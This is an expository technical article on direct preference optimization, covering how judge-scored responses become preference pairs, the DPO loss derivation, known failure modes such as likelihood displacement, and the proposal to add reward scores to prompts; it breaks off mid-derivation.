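# Adding reward scores to preference data for direct alignment of language models

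## Preference pairs, quality scores and direct preference optimization

Direct alignment methods train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Each preference pair in the data contains a prompt and two responses, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses an ordinary supervised loss to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

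Many of these pairs are made from scores. A judge model (a language model that rates or compares responses) or a reward model (a model trained to output a score for a prompt and response) scores several responses to the same prompt. The dataset's builders keep a better response and a worse one and discard the scores, so a pair scored 9 and 8 looks the same as a pair scored 9 and 1. Researchers disagree about how much the lost information matters and what to do about it. Some write the score into the prompt, some add the gap between the two scores to the training loss, some fit each response to its own score, and some would leave the training objective unchanged and use scores only to pick the pairs.

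DPO comes late in a model's training. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to respond to requests, and preference training follows. In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then let the language model generate responses and adjust it according to their rewards. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that this method must hold in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the first two and works from a fixed file of pairs. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Preferences matter most for advice, explanation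 and writing, where no such check exists.

### From four responses to one pair

Much of this work uses the UltraFeedback dataset. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, to generate a total of 255,864 responses. They also added a randomly drawn principle, such as being frank about uncertainty, to each system prompt so that the responses would differ in more than quality.

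GPT-4 then graded each response twice. In one pass, it received all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a rubric for each aspect and giving a reason for each score. In the other pass, it received each response alone, wrote a critique, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

One prompt is a question about the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B-Instruct's two-sentence answer a 3 for instruction-following because it lacked detail. It gave its own answer a 4, and longer answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each.

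In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned such grades into training data for their chat model. They took the response with the highest mean score as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. They drew at random, rather than taking the lowest scorer, to keep the data diverse and make the task harder. Suppose the LLaMA2 answer on vitamin D had the highest mean score. The rejected answer could be Falcon's, which scored two points lower on instruction-following, or UltraLM's, which scored the same. The training file records both pairs in the same form, as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

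The discarded scores are also flawed. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same outside data to both. On four human preference datasets, the model trained on aspect scores averaged 71.0% accuracy and the other averaged 69.9%. The gap was wider (65.2% against 62.0%) on the one dataset that neither model had trained on. They suspected that GPT-4's standards varied because it graded responses one at a time. Argilla, a data-annotation company, found responses with an overall score of 10 but highly negative critiques, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. It found the same mismatch in the published Zephyr pairs, so at least some of those pairs seem to have been chosen by overall score rather than by the mean of the aspect scores.

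Human raters are not much more consistent. On 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with individual human raters 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Chance agreement is 33% because ties count as a third option. Rankings also depend on what the grader was trained to reward. In *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen response above the rejected one in 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs, while a model trained to score safety did so in only 45.2%.

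### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO rests on an assumption about how quality turns into choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the underlying quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

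Under this model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. If a judge's scores were rewards on this scale, a response scored 9 would be preferred to one scored 8 in 73% of comparisons, and to one scored 1 in 99.97%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The model also implies that preferences are transitive, so if A is usually preferred to B and B to C, A is usually preferred to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real preferences violate both assumptions.

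The goal of training is high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized.

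Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution to this problem. First write the KL term as an average and divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Then move the reward into the denominator of the logarithm, where it becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That expression need not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$:

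$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimize the KL term. It reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal model.

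When the rewards are available, the objective treats a slightly worse response very differently from a bad one. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 9 and 8, the optimal model at $\beta = 1$ produces them 73% and 27% of the time. At $\beta = 10$ the split is close to even, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model produces the better response more than 99.99% of the time. If the weaker response's reward is 1 instead of 8, its share at $\beta = 1$ drops from 27% to 0.03%.

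In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can report. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

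$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, the part of the formula above that remains after the subtraction. It is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less likely.

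According to the closed-form solution, a response should gain probability over the reference model exactly when its reward exceeds the cancelled term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. A preference pair does not reveal this threshold, so the DPO loss can fall while both responses lose probability, which is one cause of the method's known failures.

Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts, and Tunstall and colleagues also use 0.1. At 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the model to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model, which is less drastic than it sounds when spread over a few hundred tokens. At 0.5, the factor is about 7. A smaller $\beta$ thus lets the model move further from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit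 in the use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing enforces it during training.

### A 9 against an 8, and a 9 against a 1

Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Every probability ratio is then 1 and every implicit reward is 0, so the loss on any pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. The gradient, which determines how the parameters move, is

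$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ at the front is the weight of the pair. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a large margin and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a large margin. At the start of training, it is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

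| Judge's scores | Score gap | DPO loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 against 8 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 9 against 1 | 8 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The updates still point in different directions because the texts differ, but the scores don't affect them, even later in training. Once the implicit reward gap on a pair reaches 2, the loss is 0.127 and the weight is 0.119, whether the judge thought the responses were nearly equal or very different in quality. The weight is still useful. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without it, the model's summaries degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

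DPO's derivation accounts for the strength of a preference through the Bradley-Terry model, where raters express a stronger preference more often. If many raters compared a response scored 9 with one scored 8 and split 73 to 27, the DPO loss on that pair would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of about 1, which matches the difference in scores. But a pair made from judge scores usually appears only once, and the higher-scored response is always labeled as preferred, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 9-against-8 pair to show that the ideal policy learned from that pair alone always produces the response scored 9. A real network also generalizes across similar pairs and may recover some of the difference in strength, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

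DPO was well suited to data from human raters who pick a winner without giving a score. But the original paper also applied it to scored responses, without using the size of the score differences. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, rated them with a sentiment classifier, and made all six possible pairs from each set of four. These pairs preserve the order of the responses but lose the distances between their scores. Cui and colleagues used those distances with UltraFeedback when they trained their own reward model, adding the score gap to its loss as a margin.

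### Rankings, score gaps and individual scores

Feedback on two responses can take three forms. A ranking records which response is better. A score gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, records how much better it is. Individual scores give each response its own number. The scores determine the gap, and the gap determines the ranking, but the gap can't be recovered from the ranking, or the scores from the gap.

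Rankings are the easiest to get from people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes them as easier to collect than ratings and less noisy. Score gaps are harder to judge because a rater has to decide how much better one response is, as well as which is better. But a judge that scores every response to a prompt two points too high will still get the gap right. Individual scores are the hardest, since a 7 for a poem and a 7 for a tax question should mean roughly the same thing. UltraFeedback used rubrics, written reasons and side-by-side grading to try to keep scores consistent, which took about eight GPT-4 calls per prompt.

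When a judge model scores the responses, the rankings and score gaps follow directly from those scores, so discarding the scores saves no work. Anthropic's Helpful collection, an older human dataset of 118,263 pairs, by contrast contains only rankings, so anyone who wants scores for it has to generate them with a model.

Scores can help distinguish preference pairs that call for different training. Viano and colleagues point out that a pair without scores might hold two good responses, two bad ones, or one of each. It makes sense to push the responses apart when one is good and the other is bad, but the model should imitate two good responses and forget two bad ones. The gap between scores distinguishes a pair scored 9 and 1 from a pair scored 9 and 8, but it can't distinguish a pair scored 9 and 8 from one scored 2 and 1. That requires the individual scores, and the judge's scale must be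 consistent across prompts.

### Three benchmarks

Most results in this field come from three tests of open-ended answers. GPT-4 or a closely related model usually grades the answers in all three. GPT-4 also scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so the evaluation is less independent of the training signal than is ideal.

AlpacaEval 2.0 mostly tests general helpfulness. A model answers 805 single-turn questions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline. The main metric is the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers.

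Arena-Hard (also called Arena-Hard-Auto) has 500 harder prompts, many of them technical, from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The judge again compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's, and the score is a win rate.

MT-Bench has 160 questions across eight areas, including mathematics, coding and roleplay. Each opening question has a fixed follow-up. GPT-4 rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean of these ratings.

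## What goes wrong when a model is trained on pairs alone

Researchers have blamed pairwise training for at least five failures. The model may unlearn good responses that lost a comparison, or learn poor ones that won. It may never learn what a top-quality answer looks like, because such answers are rare and the pairs don't identify them. The implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses can grow without limit. The chosen response can also become less likely, a failure known as likelihood displacement. The lack of reward scores explains some of these failures much better than others.

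### Good losers and poor winners

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first two failures with tiny datasets. One contains only the 9-against-8 pair, for a prompt with no other possible responses. A model that learns to always give the response scored 9 unlearns one that is almost as good. The label may also be wrong, because a single judgement is only a sample of raters' preferences, and most raters might have picked the response scored 8.

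A response with a high score should sometimes lose probability. With the scores as rewards and $\beta = 1$, the response scored 8 should fall from 50% to 27% when the only alternative is the one scored 9. But it should gain probability when there are enough bad responses to take it from. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of ten responses, one scored 9, one scored 8 and eight scored 1. A response should gain probability if its score is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is about 7.0 here. The optimal share of the response scored 8 therefore rises from 10% to 27%, but DPO on the 9-against-8 pair pushes it toward zero. Adding the score gap alone would be enough to prevent this, since the gap limits how far apart the two responses should move.

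Zhang and colleagues' other dataset has three responses, scored 9, 1 and 0. The responses scored 9 and 1 are each preferred to the one scored 0 but are never compared with each other. Training therefore pushes the probability of the response scored 0 toward zero, but the loss can approach its minimum with any split of the remaining probability between the other two. If all three start equally likely and each has its own parameter, training treats the two preferred responses identically, and the model ends up producing each half the time. With the scores as rewards and $\beta = 1$, it would produce the better one 99.95% of the time.

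Scores would fix this, but so would a third pair comparing the 9 with the 1. If a judge has already scored all three responses, that pair requires no more judging. When a prompt has only poor responses, such as a 2 and a 1, more comparisons among them would not show that the preferred response is poor, so the individual scores are needed.

The third failure, which Zhang and colleagues call reward sparsity, concerns the best answers in the dataset. A response scored 10 and a response scored 4 look the same if both won their pairs, so training gives no extra weight to the few best responses. Adding scores would identify these responses, but they would still be rare. Zhang and colleagues hope that a model that can distinguish an 8 from a 9 will extrapolate to a 10, so they put a goal score in the prompt. They also point out that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model avoids all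 three failures, because it trains directly on the score of each sampled response.

### A gap with no upper limit

In the example with scores of 9 and 8, the ideal model always produces the chosen response, but only because the rejected response is the only alternative. A real language model can answer a prompt in a huge number of ways, and the probability that training removes from the rejected response can go to any of the others.

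Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out what the DPO loss allows in that case. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Leaving out the prompt, every model that minimizes the loss must then satisfy, for each pair and any $\beta > 0$,

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} \to \infty$$

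A corollary gives two conditions that together describe every minimizer. The total probability of the rejected responses must go to zero, and each chosen response must keep some probability above zero, however small. The global optima therefore include models that put almost all their probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

For example, take a pair whose two responses start out equally likely, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. A model that gives the chosen response 90% of the time and the rejected one 9% of the time has a DPO loss of 0.585. A model that gives the chosen response once in a million tries and the rejected one once in $10^{30}$ has a loss of 0.004, although it almost never gives either response. Fisch and colleagues note that a larger $\beta$ can slow the optimizer's approach to such a solution but can't change where the optimizer ends up.

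The result describes what the loss permits, which training does not always reach, because networks share parameters across responses and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because most pairs have only one label and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much longer run, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 human-labeled pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 54.0 by epoch 100 and to 128.6 by the end.

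The rejected responses fell almost three times as far as the chosen ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this kind of imbalance to the logarithm in the loss. If a chosen response has a probability of 50%, that probability can at most double, which adds 0.69 to its log-probability, but the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit.

Fisch and colleagues also use a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to show where the probability can go. Suppose the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". They differ only in one word, so training raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Eventually the most likely three-word output is "cat cat cat", and the probability of "the cat sat" falls toward zero. The chosen response loses probability faster when it shares more words with the rejected one.

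Real-valued reward scores can stop the implicit reward gap between two responses from growing forever, because the difference between their scores gives the gap a finite target. Fisch and colleagues train on that target directly. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, sets a finite target without scores, but it uses the same target for every pair.

Even with a finite target, training on pairs constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If the chosen response scores 9, the rejected one scores 8, and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is to make the chosen response about 22,000 times as likely as the rejected one, assuming they start out equally likely. A model can meet this target whether it gives the chosen response a probability of 90% or one in a million. Fisch and colleagues prove that matching the reward differences yields the optimal model, but their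 proof requires training data that covers every possible pair of responses.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the GPT-2 run, the chosen responses lost probability along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. (Others use the term more narrowly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of both probabilities to go to zero.)

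Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if probability moves from the chosen response to others about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They suspect that it is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there. In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement does damage. The usual training statistics don't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a model can get better at favoring the chosen response over the rejected one without generating better responses.

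To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced the task to a single prompt with one-token answers, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

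These results show that several causes proposed earlier aren't necessary. The effect doesn't require a large dataset, long responses or a small model, and it also appeared when Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning.

Their own explanation starts from how a language model picks a token. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the model gives the token a raw score (a logit) of $W_z \cdot h$. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the tokens whose logits rise most are those whose unembeddings align best with that difference, and these may not include the chosen token.

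A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. Let "No" be $(-3, 1)$, "Never" $(-3, -1)$ and "Yes" $(3, 2)$, where the first coordinate encodes agreement and the second mildness. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels their shared disagreement and leaves $(0, 2)$, so training moves $h$ toward mildness alone. For a small step in that direction, the logits change in the proportions +2 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average change is 2.2. The logit for "No" rises by less than this average, so the probability of "No" falls, while the probability of "Yes" rises.

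The real vectors have the same pattern. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" has a length of 0.16 in the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. If a network represents the chosen and rejected responses in similar ways, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related effect as semantic spillover. After one training step on a pair, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability, while the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed.

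Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how fast the chosen response gains or loses probability. It contains the inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. They found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice, set them all to 1, and obtained the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

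Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The score is zero when the two sums are identical and negative when they point in unrelated directions. Although it is called a score, it measures the similarity of the two responses rather than their quality. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and requires no judge.

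"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tests whether the CHES score, a measure of similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, predicts how much probability the chosen responses lose in training. The paper ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, takes subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest to the highest, and runs DPO on each subset separately. The higher the CHES scores, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and on the lowest-scoring subset they gained probability. The result held for several models and on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the loss.

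Some of the CHES score's predictive power on UltraFeedback may come from response length. Hidden embeddings in current models almost always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for length in their next experiment.

### Training a model to refuse

That experiment tested whether displacement could undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to rank pairs in which both responses had the same label.

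DPO had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. As training favored one refusal over the other, probability moved to answers that complied with the request, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes".

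Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the chosen response also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. So the filter works in this setting, though it requires discarding at least 85% of the data. Razin and colleagues leave open whether it would help with general instruction-following.

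### Similar responses and close scores

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to similarity between the responses as the model represents them, which a score gap does not measure. A correct solution to an arithmetic problem and a copy with one wrong digit are nearly the same text, yet a judge might score them 10 and 1. Two essays on opposite sides of a question can share very little and both score 8. The refusal result therefore does not by itself support using score gaps, even if the two refusals would score 9 and 8.

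In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using the reward model. This suggests that it made little difference which of two refusals had the higher reward.

Their theory also covers losses that include score gaps, such as REBEL, which trains the model to match the difference between two rewards. In the formula for the chosen response's probability, the choice of loss appears only as a positive multiplier. At a given point in training, a score gap can therefore change the size of a pair's update to the model, but not its direction. It can also make the updates stop sooner, which should limit the damage from pairs whose responses are similar and close in score. For the arithmetic pair, a large gap would keep the updates going.

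Training should probably make a chosen response less likely if it scored 2, but not if it scored 9. A loss could use individual scores to make this distinction by setting a separate target for each response, provided it had a good estimate of the threshold $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define closeness differently in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They treat a pair as noisy when the reference model assigns the two responses about the same likelihood, and they object that filtering out such pairs discards useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. It uses no quality scores.

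### Squeezing and misspecification

Some researchers think displacement comes mainly from the push against the rejected response, not from similarity. In this explanation, called the squeezing effect, lowering one response's probability must raise others, and the increase tends to go to the responses that are already most likely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show this with a toy classifier in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. After training it to predict class 0, they pushed down the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. According to their analysis, the push makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

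Razin and colleagues had already objected to the squeezing explanation. Its proponents derived it in a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the simultaneous push toward the chosen response always keeps it from losing probability. Luo and colleagues also assume fixed embeddings and analyze the push toward the chosen response separately from the push away from the rejected one, so the objection applies to their theory too. Their experiments are stronger evidence than their theory. When they changed the optimizer to correct for curvature in the output layer, the chosen responses in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B gained probability, and the models' most confident responses stopped gaining it. Both mechanisms may operate in real networks, and neither involves missing scores.

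*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a failure that would occur even with perfect preference data. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. A real model can't, so DPO finds the closest fit, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. When almost all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ because raters mostly prefer A. Raising $\theta$ also makes B, the best response, less likely. At $\beta = 2$, $\theta$ settles near 0.5, B's probability drops from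 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If most comparisons had been between A and B, training would have lowered $\theta$ and favored B.

The example assumes exact optimization and unlimited comparisons. With that many comparisons, the score gaps can already be inferred from how often raters choose one response over another. They choose A over C 73% of the time, for instance, which implies a reward difference of 1. Adding the score gap to the loss would therefore contribute nothing. Gopalan and colleagues instead add an adjustable variable for each response in the training data, which lets the loss fit rewards that the model can't represent.

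| Failure | Proposed cause | Could a score remove it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning of good responses | One label turns a near-tie into a total win | Yes. The score gap limits how far the rejected response should fall |
| Learning of poor chosen responses | A win looks the same whatever the winner's quality | Yes, with individual scores. An extra pair also works if the prompt has a better response |
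| Top responses go unrecognized | They are rare, and pairs do not mark them | Partly. Scores identify them but do not add more |
| Implicit reward gap grows without limit | The loss keeps falling as the gap widens | Yes, with the score gap. A fixed target without scores also works |
| Probability moves to responses outside the data | The loss constrains only the ratio within each pair | Not with the score gap alone. Training must also cover other responses or constrain absolute probabilities |
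| Likelihood displacement | Similar hidden embeddings (Razin and colleagues) or the squeezing effect (Luo and colleagues) | Not with the score gap, though it may limit the damage. Individual scores could set a target for the chosen response |
| Best response loses probability despite perfect comparisons | The model cannot represent the true rewards, and some pairs dominate the data (Gopalan and colleagues) | Not with the score gap, which the comparisons already reveal |

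## The case for putting the score in the prompt

Individual scores could in principle stop a model from unlearning good responses or learning poor ones. Reward-augmented data, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, adds these scores to the training prompts. It changes only the preference pairs and leaves the DPO loss as it is. Each pair appears twice, once with each response's score in the prompt as the target. The model learns to produce responses of the quality the prompt specifies, and when the model is used, the target is always 10.

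### How one pair becomes two

Ordinary preference training treats a higher score as better. Zhang and colleagues instead reward closeness to a goal score $g$, the target written in the prompt:

$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score. A response whose score matches the goal gets the maximum reward of 0. A response that scores three points above or below the goal gets −9.

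For the pair scored 9 and 8, a goal of 9 keeps the original order because the response scored 9 earns 0 and the other earns −1. A goal of 8 swaps these rewards, so the response scored 8 becomes the chosen one. Any pair with unequal scores gives two records in the same way.

| Original pair | Goal score | Chosen | Rejected | Reward of chosen | Reward of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
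| 9 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −64 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | −64 |

Zhang and colleagues put the goal score in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. The prompt tells the assistant to respond while implicitly achieving a given overall score, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). For models that don't support system prompts, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-It, they put the same text before the request. They then run ordinary DPO on the doubled dataset, with the same settings as for the original dataset ($\beta = 0.01$, batches of 256 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$).

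The main argument for this method is that it makes use of every response. Ordinary DPO only trains the model to avoid a rejected response, even one that scored 8. This method also trains the model to favor that response when the target score in the prompt is 8. A chosen response that scored 2 becomes an example of a 2, and training never favors it when the target is 9 or 10.

The method is also easy to adopt. It works with any direct alignment loss and doesn't require converting the judge's scale into units of log-probability. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100, the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct changed by less than two points. The prompt can hold several scores, and they tried one version with five, including helpfulness and honesty. The method can also be used without a judge on datasets that contain only rankings, because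 after one round of DPO, the implicit reward of each response can serve as its score for a second round.

But the 9-against-8 pair also shows a weakness in the main argument. When the goal is 9, the ideal policy for this pair always gives the response scored 9, just as it does under ordinary DPO. It still gives the response scored 8 when the goal is 8, but nobody requests that goal when using the model. The method can therefore reduce the unlearning of good responses only if what the model learns at one goal carries over to another.

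Carry-over also matters for the goal users will set in deployment, which is 10. A goal of 10 appears in training only when one response in the pair scored 10, so the 9-against-8 pair never trains the model at that goal. The reward function would allow a third record for that pair, with a goal of 10 and the original order, because 9 is closer to 10 than 8 is. Adding such a record for every pair would train the model on all of them at a goal of 10. But it would also teach the model that a response that scored 4 is the right answer to a request for a 10 whenever the alternative scored 2, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

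### Why the model can't ignore the goal score

Reversing half of the records has a strong effect on what the model can learn. Let $d_9$ be the implicit reward of the response scored 9 minus that of the response scored 8 when the goal is 9, and let $d_8$ be the same difference when the goal is 8. The two records together contribute

$$-\log\sigma(d_9) - \log\sigma(-d_8)$$

Suppose the model ignores the goal, so that $d_9 = d_8 = d$. The loss becomes

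$$L(d) = -\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

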